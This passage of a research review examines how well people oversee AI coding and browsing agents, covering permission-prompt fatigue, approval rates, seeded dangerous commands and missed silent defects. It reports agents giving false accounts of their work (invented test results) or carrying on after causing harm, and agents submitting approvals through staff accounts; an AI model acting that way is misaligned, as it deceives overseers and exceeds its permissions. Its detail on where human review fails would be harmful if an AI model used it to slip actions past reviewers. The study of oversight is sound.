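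Stakes also matter. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the effect of rarity, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback* reports that people's own motivation does too. A reviewer who pays more attention when the stakes rise may therefore never have switched to a lower-effort strategy.

### Whether tired people decide differently

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions uses up mental effort and makes later decisions worse. The best-known example is Danziger and colleagues' 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings. According to *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, the study found that prisoners were more likely to get a favourable decision early in the day, and that their chances recovered after the board's lunch break. Other studies have found that doctors prescribe more antibiotics or opioids later in the day.

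Fatigue seems to lead to refusals in the parole study but to more prescriptions in the medical ones. The usual explanation is that tired people choose whatever is easiest, such as keeping a prisoner in prison or prescribing the pills a patient wants. At an approval gate, the easiest choice is normally to approve. But if researchers decide what counts as easy only after seeing the results, almost any change over a day can look like fatigue.

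In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of much of the research. They also report that critics of the parole study mainly argued that it overestimated the effect. One attempt to repeat the study found a weaker effect, and later studies of courts have given mixed results.

To avoid these problems, Andersson and colleagues published their predictions and methods before they had access to the data. They studied a Swedish medical helpline where nurses use a five-level scale to rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone. Calls reach the nurses in essentially random order. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, which is the safe option, and would more often give their personal default, the rating they chose most for that type of call.

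The study's best comparison used the hours between 1 and 5 p.m., when two shifts overlap and take calls from the same pool of patients. Morning-shift nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had worked 0.6 hours and taken about four. A second comparison used calls just before and just after a break.

| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Estimated effect of fatigue | 95% credible interval |
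|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning against afternoon shift | Personal default | 6,158 | Odds ratio 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 |
| Morning against afternoon shift | Urgency rating | 9,648 | 0.05 standard deviations | −0.002 to 0.102 |
| Before against after a break | Personal default | 2,779 | Odds ratio 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 |
| Before against after a break | Urgency rating | 3,794 | −0.04 standard deviations | −0.103 to 0.020 |

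An odds ratio of 1 or a difference of 0 means no effect. In every test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if there was no effect as if the predicted effect existed. The ratios are this high partly because the analysis treated even enormous effects as plausible beforehand, which makes any small estimate look like evidence of no effect, so the intervals are a better guide. During the overlap, nurses gave their default rating on about half of the calls, so even an odds ratio of 1.20 would mean a rise of less than five percentage points.

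The same data would have supported decision fatigue if the researchers had looked only at the time of day. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 a.m., 19.3% around 6 p.m. and 21.1% around midnight. This probably reflects the callers more than the nurses, since people call about different problems at different times of day and local clinics are open only for part of it. Similarly, if a company found that its reviewers approved more agent actions in the late afternoon, the cause could be fatigue or a change in the actions they were reviewing.

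The helpline results make a large, general effect of fatigue unlikely within a normal shift, but they don't rule it out at an approval gate. The researchers inferred fatigue from hours worked and didn't ask the nurses how tired they were. A typical helpline call also lasts more than six minutes and involves a person who needs help, so it may hold attention better than the two-hundredth request to run a command.

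### Signs of a change in the decision rule

The test of personal defaults is the most direct test of a shortcut in any of this research. A nurse who relied on her usual rating instead of weighing each caller's symptoms would have given that rating more often. The test found no such change, but it would have missed other shortcuts, such as relying on one symptom, if they led to a similar mix of ratings.

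Financial analysts may behave differently. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which found that analysts were less accurate and relied more on heuristics on days when they issued many forecasts. Andersson and colleagues give rounded forecasts as an example of a heuristic in such studies.

Of the evidence here, these forecasts come closest to showing a switch of strategy under heavy volume. But an analyst with many forecasts to make also has less time for each one, so the cause could be fatigue, time pressure or a deliberate choice. She could also arrive at a round number by doing her usual analysis less thoroughly, without switching strategy.

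Clinicians may also take a shortcut with repeated reminders by giving the same answer as last time. When they had overridden the first reminder for a patient, they overrode later copies 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% when they had followed the first one. Clinicians who repeat their last answer without reconsidering it would miss any change in the patient's condition. However, the same pattern could appear if clinicians reconsider the reminder each time and find that their reason for ignoring it still applies.

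People can also habituate, or learn that what they're looking for is rare, without adopting a new rule. In two of these studies, eye tracking recorded how people's attention changed but not how they combined what they saw.

The causal evidence is therefore strongest for habituation and rarity, which researchers have manipulated in experiments, and nearly as strong for lack of time. The best test of fatigue found little or no effect. Evidence that people deliberately switch to a strategy that takes less effort comes mainly from the laboratory choice experiments, in which time pressure changed people's search only slightly. None of the studies of warnings, alerts, patents, rare targets or tired nurses directly observed people replacing one decision rule with another, even when approvals or misses rose sharply.

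## What reviewers of agent actions catch as prompts accumulate

Few researchers have measured what people catch when they approve an agent's actions one after another. The main source is Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes an experiment on how well people review Claude Code's permission prompts.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also ran the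 same commands through auto mode, its automated check.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

(The 137 and the 110 follow by subtraction from the numbers that Anthropic published.)

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers would also have been a poor backup for auto mode. They rejected only 5% of the dangerous commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

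Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is steep but explains few of the misses, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. If they had kept the early catch rate throughout, they would have rejected about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and still approved 874.

Low stakes may partly explain this. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and the effort-accuracy account predicts that people put less work into a decision when being right is worth less to them. Some may have reasoned that a destructive command could do no real harm in a test environment. But people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be more careful than usual, so developers at work could do better or worse than these testers.

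Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. Willison (2026), commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through. He asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

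The 13.6% describes the average tester in this setting, not what a careful reviewer could do. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic itself called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

People have done much better in tests where bad requests were common. Half of the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were malicious, and volunteers with a conventional prompt caught 45% of them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. Players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, but they also blocked many harmless ones, including a routine command to clear old build files that 45% of players blocked.

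Research on rare targets would predict this, but rarity isn't the only difference. The players knew that the point of the game was to spot threats, whereas Anthropic's testers had a coding task to complete.

### Whether people changed or different people were tested

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early result of 17% and the late result of 5% come from different people. Unless the two groups were otherwise alike, the decline isn't evidence that individual testers changed. Randomly assigning the dangerous prompt's position would have made the groups alike, but Anthropic's article doesn't explain how the position was chosen.

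Suppose the vendor made the swap after a fixed time, such as half an hour. Most testers who had answered 50 prompts by then would be those who click quickly. If careful testers always catch 25% and hasty ones always catch 3%, the group's catch rate falls from 17% to 5% when the share of careful testers falls from 64% to 9%. The results would show this decline even though no tester had become less careful.

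The article also doesn't give the size of the late group, which matters. If all the testers were in either the 17% group or the 5% group, about 300 saw the dangerous command late, and chance probably wouldn't explain the difference. But Anthropic may have left out groups in between. If only 40 testers had seen 50 or more prompts, 5% would be two people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

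The late commands were no harder for auto mode to recognise, since it blocked about the same share of them regardless of session length. Greater difficulty is therefore a less likely explanation for the result, although people may find different commands difficult than auto mode does.

The article also doesn't report how often testers rejected ordinary commands, so a reader can't tell whether the late testers were worse at recognising dangerous ones or only more inclined to approve. Suppose the early testers rejected 4% of ordinary commands. Their d′, which measures how well people tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones, would be 0.80. If the late testers rejected 0.7% of ordinary commands, their d′ would be the same, and they would only have been more inclined to approve. If they still rejected 4%, their d′ would be about 0.11, which is close to guessing.

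### Which causes fit the decline

Even if the vendor did randomise the position, the decline would fit all five causes of weaker review. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has seen the same kind of box dozens of times and has probably seen only harmless requests. She has also been working longer, may be hurrying to finish, and has had many chances to learn that approving without reading saves effort and has no consequences for her.

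Research on warnings, rare targets and helpline nurses suggests that habituation and learning that problems are rare are more likely causes than fatigue, but that research covers other tasks. Anthropic's results can't separate these causes, because all of them increase with the number of earlier prompts.

Wauters's game has a similar problem. Players missed fewer threats after the first few commands, then more towards the end of a run. Wauters thinks this may be a sign of permission fatigue, but notes that players were also running out of time. The average run had only about ten decisions, so the results provide little evidence about what happens after fifty.

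### Why an approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier in 2026. It acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but interprets the high rate as a sign that many users approve reflexively. Many users may well do that, but the approval rate is poor evidence that they do.

If b is the share of requests that are harmful, and H and F are again the shares of harmful and good requests that a reviewer rejects, then:

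approval rate = 1 − b × H − (1 − b) × F

The table assumes that 1% of requests are harmful.

| Catch rate (H) | Approval rate if she rejects no good requests | Share of good requests she must reject for an approval rate of 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.00% | 2.02% |
| 17% | 99.83% | 2.86% |
| 13.6% | 99.86% | 2.89% |
| 5% | 99.95% | 2.98% |
| 0% | 100.00% | 3.03% |

A perfect reviewer and one who catches 13.6% of harmful actions have approval rates less than one percentage point apart. If the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, the approval rate rises by only 0.12 percentage points, or about one extra approval in 800 requests. A company that watched only the approval rate would be unlikely to notice that fall.

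The last column shows that a 97% approval rate is compatible with any catch rate. Users can reject a harmless command for ordinary reasons, such as preferring another way to do the job, and a small change in how often they do so hides any information about safety in the approval rate.

When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, and Anthropic takes this higher rate as a sign that they look at plans more closely. But a developer may reject a plan because it is incomplete or not what she had in mind, and such faults are probably far more common in plans than in commands to run the tests. The gap between 3% and 39% could therefore come from what users are reviewing as well as how carefully they review it.

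A recorded approval may not be a person's decision. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a fintech startup where coding agents used the staff's accounts. The startup merged a change into the main version of its code 71 times based on an approval that an agent had submitted through a person's account. The platform recorded these approvals exactly as it would have recorded the person's own.

### Permissions that outlast the prompt

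Approval rates also leave out every action that a user has exempted from review. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules almost as broad, such as allowing every Python command. (Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.) A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

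These settings are the clearest record of a changed decision rule in any of Anthropic's data. A developer who used to judge each Python command and now allows them all has gone from considering several cues to considering one, the program's name. Her settings file shows only the new rule, so she may have been approving Python commands on that basis for months before she added it. The file also doesn't show whether she was tired of prompts or had good reason to think the commands were safe.

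The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Part of this growth would happen even if users remained just as careful, because a rule stays in place until someone deletes it.

### Experienced users and complex tasks

Permissions also become broader with experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with its models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of their sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

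Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, approving fewer steps doesn't necessarily mean less oversight.

The interruptions are weak evidence of this. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that doesn't stop for approval can also do more in a single turn, which gives the user more to interrupt. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input.

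The comparison between new and experienced users also has a selection problem. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. These are self-reports, but they give some reason to doubt that people who delegate more make up for it elsewhere, or that experienced users have merely shifted their attention to where it is more useful.

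In Anthropic's data from companies that build their own agents on its models, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected a person where there was none.

The figures measure how many actions have a person involved, which covers much more than approving an action. They don't measure how carefully anyone examines those actions, so they don't show that reviewers give up when the work gets hard. Anthropic's explanation is that complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical, and that these tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. In Claude Code, people interrupted more often as tasks became more complex. Complexity and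 volume rise together in this data, so it can't be used to separate their effects.

Growing trust may also be justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A reviewer who sensibly steps in less because the agent makes fewer mistakes would leave records much like those of a reviewer who has stopped paying attention.

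### Longer sequences outside Anthropic

Independent experiments on approval prompts are too short to test what happens after the 50th prompt. Hossain and colleagues had each volunteer make 12 decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in about 15 minutes.

Some work assumes the decline instead of measuring it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The best policy for prompting users depended on the assumed strength of this fatigue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that routine approvals encourage quick, heuristic judgement and that people don't easily return to careful thinking in the middle of a task. They draw on research into automation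 and AI use in general and report no new measurements of reviewers.

The longest independent sequences come from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 people over seven months as they reviewed pull requests from coding agents, which are finished changes that the agent proposes to add to a project. When the researchers divided each person's reviews into an early and a late period, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. (The rest were mostly comments without a verdict, so a low approval rate here doesn't mean that reviewers rejected most of the work.)

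The same projects' approval rates for code written by people fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything, and general fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers also wrote less about agents' code. They averaged 1.01 comments on specific lines per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. The reviewers who became more approving tended to be those who commented less.

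The researchers think that this fits habituation better than justified trust, because a reviewer whose trust had merely grown would keep inspecting as thoroughly. But comments usually point out problems, so reviewers would also write fewer if the code had fewer problems. The study did not measure code quality, and the companies behind the agents updated them during the seven months. Approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, which suggests that better agents are not the whole explanation. Still, reviewers might learn with experience which tasks to give an agent, and would then receive better code.

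The study also shows why the time before an approval can be a misleading measure of how long a reviewer spent on a change. The median wait between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because changes sat in a growing queue. The records don't show how long anyone spent reviewing them.

These reviewers had also done few reviews, with a median of 17 each. Only 52 people had done 50 or more, and those were spread over weeks or months, whereas a Claude Code user might answer 50 prompts in an afternoon.

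### What would reveal a change of strategy

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists evidence a firm could use to show that human approval is real, including how long people take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, what information the prompt displayed, and the quality of a sample of reviews. It also recommends mixing faulty proposals in with real ones to see whether reviewers notice, and blocking the faulty ones before they do any damage.

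This evidence could establish that review has weakened. To show that a reviewer has switched strategies, researchers would also need to know which cues still affect her answers. They could use seeded test actions, which are known bad actions made harmless, together with similar actions that are safe. In the branch example, three test requests are enough to tell four rules apart:

| Rule | Requested deletion on the shared server, no other copy | Same deletion, but her colleague has copies | Unrequested deletion on the shared server, no other copy |
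|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh all the cues | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| Approve whatever matches the task | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| Refuse every deletion on a shared server | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Approve by default | Approve | Approve | Approve |

If a reviewer's answers fit the first row early in a session and the second row after 50 prompts, she may have switched from weighing the cues to matching the task, or she may have run out of time to check whether a copy existed. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to record whether she opened the information about the copy. If she opened it early on but later approved without opening it, she might be following a new rule or just searching less. If she opened it every time but it no longer changed her answer, a new rule would be much more likely.

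Reading time would also help, but it would have to include only the time she spent looking at the open request, unlike the hours that a pull request spends in a queue. If her reading time fell while her answers still fitted the first row, she would have become faster without changing her rule. An approval that came too quickly for her to have read the command would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping.

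A single set of three answers could be due to luck, so the researchers would need many reviewers and would have to place each test request at a random position. They couldn't put many tests in one session, because frequent bad requests would make reviewers more vigilant.

Few teams have the data for such an analysis. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they log or audit their agents' actions. Even a log of those actions would not show what the reviewer read before approving them.

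## What happens when the agent's work is hard to check

A reviewer who gets three requests a day can still approve a harmful one if she can't work out what it would do. If a request had 15 relevant cues instead of 5, weighing them all would take about 60 mental operations instead of 20, even if each cue were just as easy to establish. Checking only one cue would take no more work than before, so the effort-accuracy account predicts that reviewers will take more shortcuts as requests become more complex.

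Research on AI agents hasn't tested this prediction directly. It has mostly measured what people miss when the work is hard to check. The experiments that varied complexity come from older research on automated advice, mainly in medicine.

### Commands that hide their effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents that damaged or leaked users' files or had flaws that could let them do so. In 31 of these reports, part of the cause was an approval prompt that didn't show what the command would do. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

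Some approval prompts are uninformative because they show too much. In one example, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file. Codex requests approval for a script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement, and searches the file for both words. The user has to read all of this to approve a one-word change. The prompt also has an option to turn off future approval requests for `sed -i`, a general command for editing files, so a user who chooses it is approving edits to other files too.

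Short commands can be just as hard to judge. One agent tried to delete a file named "~". In a shell command, that character stands for the user's home folder unless it is quoted or escaped. The agent did neither, and the command deleted the home folder. A reviewer could have caught the mistake by reading the command, but only if they knew the rule and noticed that the agent hadn't followed it. The command `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script does, so even an expert would have to open the script to judge it.

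Reviewers can't count on the agent to report damage afterwards. Among cases of actual harm or a demonstrated attack where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11%. Of the cases where reports said whether users could recover their data, 40% involved some permanent loss.

These reports can't show how often reviewers see uninformative prompts, because people seldom write about an obscure command that did no harm. They also can't show whether a clearer prompt would have changed anyone's answer. The paper also reports that 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but that figure is probably too high because people who never notice damage don't report it.

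### Long records of an agent's actions

When an agent finishes a task, a person may have to judge the whole record of what it did all at once. Mitchell and colleagues describe such records as dense, produced faster than people can review them, and scattered across components that may change or disappear.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review records of an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

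Participants began by running three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

The participants did much better when the task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, failing in one of nine attempts. In that attempt, the record incorrectly listed three items as added, when the cart had only two. The participant believed the record, and reading it more carefully would not have revealed the error.

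In the next study, participants judged finished answers with the help of one of three summaries:

| Summary | What it emphasised | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps, in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | The answer, with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | What the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

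Each summary came with its own tasks, which may explain some of these differences. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

Judging an answer by whether the process looks sensible is a shortcut that often works. Participants also used the process to find real errors, such as a step the agent had left out. The shortcut fails when the plan is sound but the agent carries out one step badly. A flowchart shows the plan clearly but makes it easy to overlook how the agent carried out each step, which may be why participants missed the most errors with it.

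For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification. The interface marked each requirement with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this interface and half with a display much like the original. Half of the answers were wrong.

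| Measure | Original display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when they identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. The intervals are very wide, so the interface may not have made people faster at all, and the evidence that it made them more confident in their mistakes is only a little stronger.

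The small gain in accuracy looks even less impressive because the new interface didn't help participants catch more wrong answers. The averages in the paper imply that they identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole gain came from the correct answers, of which they accepted 22 with the original display and all 24 with the new one.

The check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong, so a reviewer who relied on the marks was relying on the agent's own judgement.

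Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. This is a poor way to save effort, because the easiest part to check isn't necessarily the most important.

### Defects that pass the tests

Computer code allows a cleaner test because researchers can plant a known defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which the checks missed. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

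Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed it.

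Dissanayake and colleagues used logs, messages and video to trace how far each person got. The 43 misses break down as follows:

| Where the review broke down | Misses |
|---|---|
| The person ran only the required checks | 6 |
| The person checked further, but only in a generic way, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| The person tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
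| The person produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the person never had evidence of the defect. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so few of the misses look like rubber-stamping. Their checks could have revealed some other faults in the code but not this one.

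Accepting code because it passes its tests is a one-cue rule, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers also relied on it. This rule could explain why the six people stopped after the required checks. The 23 who made generic checks may have been trying to save effort, or they may have been willing to work harder but not known what to test.

Programming knowledge seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

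The type of defect mattered even more. Nine of 12 people resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 resolved the scheduling defect, in which code that merged overlapping classes in the same room also merged two classes when one ended exactly when the next began. Both tasks involved a single short function, so the amount of material to review doesn't explain the difference. To find the scheduling defect, a reviewer has to think of a case that the example doesn't suggest.

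This experiment shows that people can miss most silent defects even in short pieces of code, at least when little is at stake. One participant said they would have checked more carefully if the tasks had felt less low-stakes. The experiment can't show that people review differently as work becomes harder, because it varied whether a defect was visible but not how complex the work was.

### Signs that a reviewer has missed something

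Reviewers in this experiment usually didn't know when they had failed to check something properly, so they wouldn't have known to ask for help. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared the same person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the task where they succeeded. Comparisons between people were less helpful because someone who generally gives high ratings doesn't necessarily check more than someone who gives low ones.

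Time spent on a task was the strongest sign of whether participants resolved the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. This gap overstates how much longer successful reviewers spent looking, because their time also includes fixing the defect and testing the code again.

When tasks differ, the time people spend reviewing is also a poor guide to whether they catch defects. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the scheduling task, where almost everyone missed the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the refund task, where most people found it.

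Gaze did not consistently distinguish the tasks where participants resolved the defect from those where they missed it. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, and in the successful tasks their eyes came to rest less often (147 times a minute, against 167) and made smaller jumps. But this comparison mixes different people. Among the 16 participants who resolved one defect and missed the other, the eyes came to rest about seven more times a minute in the successful task, and the difference in jump size was no longer significant.

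After adjusting for time and other factors, Dissanayake and colleagues couldn't tell whether gaze was related to success. The gaze measures in this analysis describe how people's eyes moved, not which facts they looked at, and a reviewer's eyes can move the same way over the line with the defect as over the line above it. The result therefore doesn't undermine process tracing in general.

Typing was a clearer sign than gaze of whether participants had resolved a defect. Unexpectedly, they spent more of the time not typing when they resolved a defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%). They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases. Software that treated pauses as a sign of inattention could therefore flag some of the best reviewers.

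Even simple measures of checking can lead to different conclusions about who checked more thoroughly. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with AI advice, recorded time, clicks and pages visited. On one level of information in the first task, people who had been warned about system errors spent an average of 121 seconds, compared with 234 for the control group, but they clicked slightly more often, 33 times compared with 28.

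### What people learn from a visible failure

A visible failure might make people check the next piece of work more carefully. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with a visible failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. The researchers suggest that the failure made people more alert and that a single success undid the effect.

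The numbers don't fit this explanation well. Participants resolved about 40% of silent defects when they hadn't yet met the visible failure in that round. If their alertness had only worn off, the rate should have returned to about 40%, but it fell to 9%. Something else was probably involved, such as harder tasks or less careful people. Only six people contributed to the 9% figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

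Feedback on their own mistakes may have had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw whether their solutions had really worked. They then resolved 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They went beyond the required checks about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91%), but recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%.

This improvement contrasts with the decline that Anthropic's testers showed over a long series of prompts, but the situations differ in many ways. These participants met a faulty result in four of their six tasks and were told about errors they had missed, while a reviewer of routine commands may go weeks without either. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because the study had no comparison group without feedback.

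Research on industrial control systems suggests that people learn to watch for the particular kind of failure they have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people operate a simulated system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss a fault, while the others only heard that it might fail.

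People who had experienced a miss relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults that the aid had missed. But they trusted its diagnoses as much as the others did and were just as likely to act on a wrong one. Similarly, practice with one letter in the visual-search study mainly helped people find that letter.

### Experiments that varied complexity

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue, such as an alert, instead of looking for information oneself. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found the bias even when people had only one task, typically when they had to make a diagnosis and it was hard to verify whether the automation was right. Researchers had generally believed that it arose only when people had several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera warned that the literature was fragmented and that few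 studies had reported a statistical comparison with a control group.

If automation bias happens because work is hard to check, people should make more errors on more complex tasks. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 120 medical students who prescribed medicines for fictional patients. Every patient's list included one medicine that would be dangerous for them. Simple cases had three medicines and three other facts to consider, such as allergies or test results, while complex cases had eight medicines and nine other facts.

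The students could look up any medicine in a reference built into the software. In some cases the software also gave alerts, either correct or wrong. Wrong alerts flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one. The researchers had told students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check the reference. The table shows how many students failed to catch the dangerous medicine.

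| Alerts | Simple case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| Correct | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| Wrong | 79.2% | 75.0% |

Wrong alerts made students miss dangerous medicines far more often, but the complexity of the case made almost no difference. Complexity also didn't make students more likely to obey a false alarm about a safe medicine, which they left out in 69.2% of simple cases and 64.2% of complex ones. Interrupting them while they were reading a reference had no detectable effect either.

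Without alerts, greater complexity raised the share of students who wrongly left out a safe medicine from 3.3% to 12.5%. This was its only significant effect, so it led to more mistaken rejections but not more mistaken approvals.

Lyell and colleagues suggest that the complex cases may not have differed enough from the simple ones, since students without alerts missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines even in the simple cases. However, the students did find the complex cases more mentally demanding.

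Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analyzed logs from the same experiment in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. Among students who opened any references, the share of time spent reading them fell from 33.6% in simple cases to 19.5% in complex ones. But students were about equally likely to open the reference for the dangerous medicine in both kinds of case.

The fall in the share of time is partly an effect of having more prescriptions to type. The median student took 165 seconds for a simple case and 325 for a complex one, which implies roughly 55 seconds of reading in the first and 63 in the second. Students therefore read for about as long in total but spread that time over eight medicines instead of three, or about 8 seconds per medicine instead of 18. (These are rough figures, because the medians include students who opened no references.)

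Reading each reference more quickly is acceleration and isn't evidence of a new decision rule. This fits the early choice experiments, in which adding attributes didn't change people's rule either. The prescribing study might also have missed a switch in rules because many students already used a shortcut in the simple cases. Someone who always follows the alerts doesn't need a new rule when there are more medicines to check.

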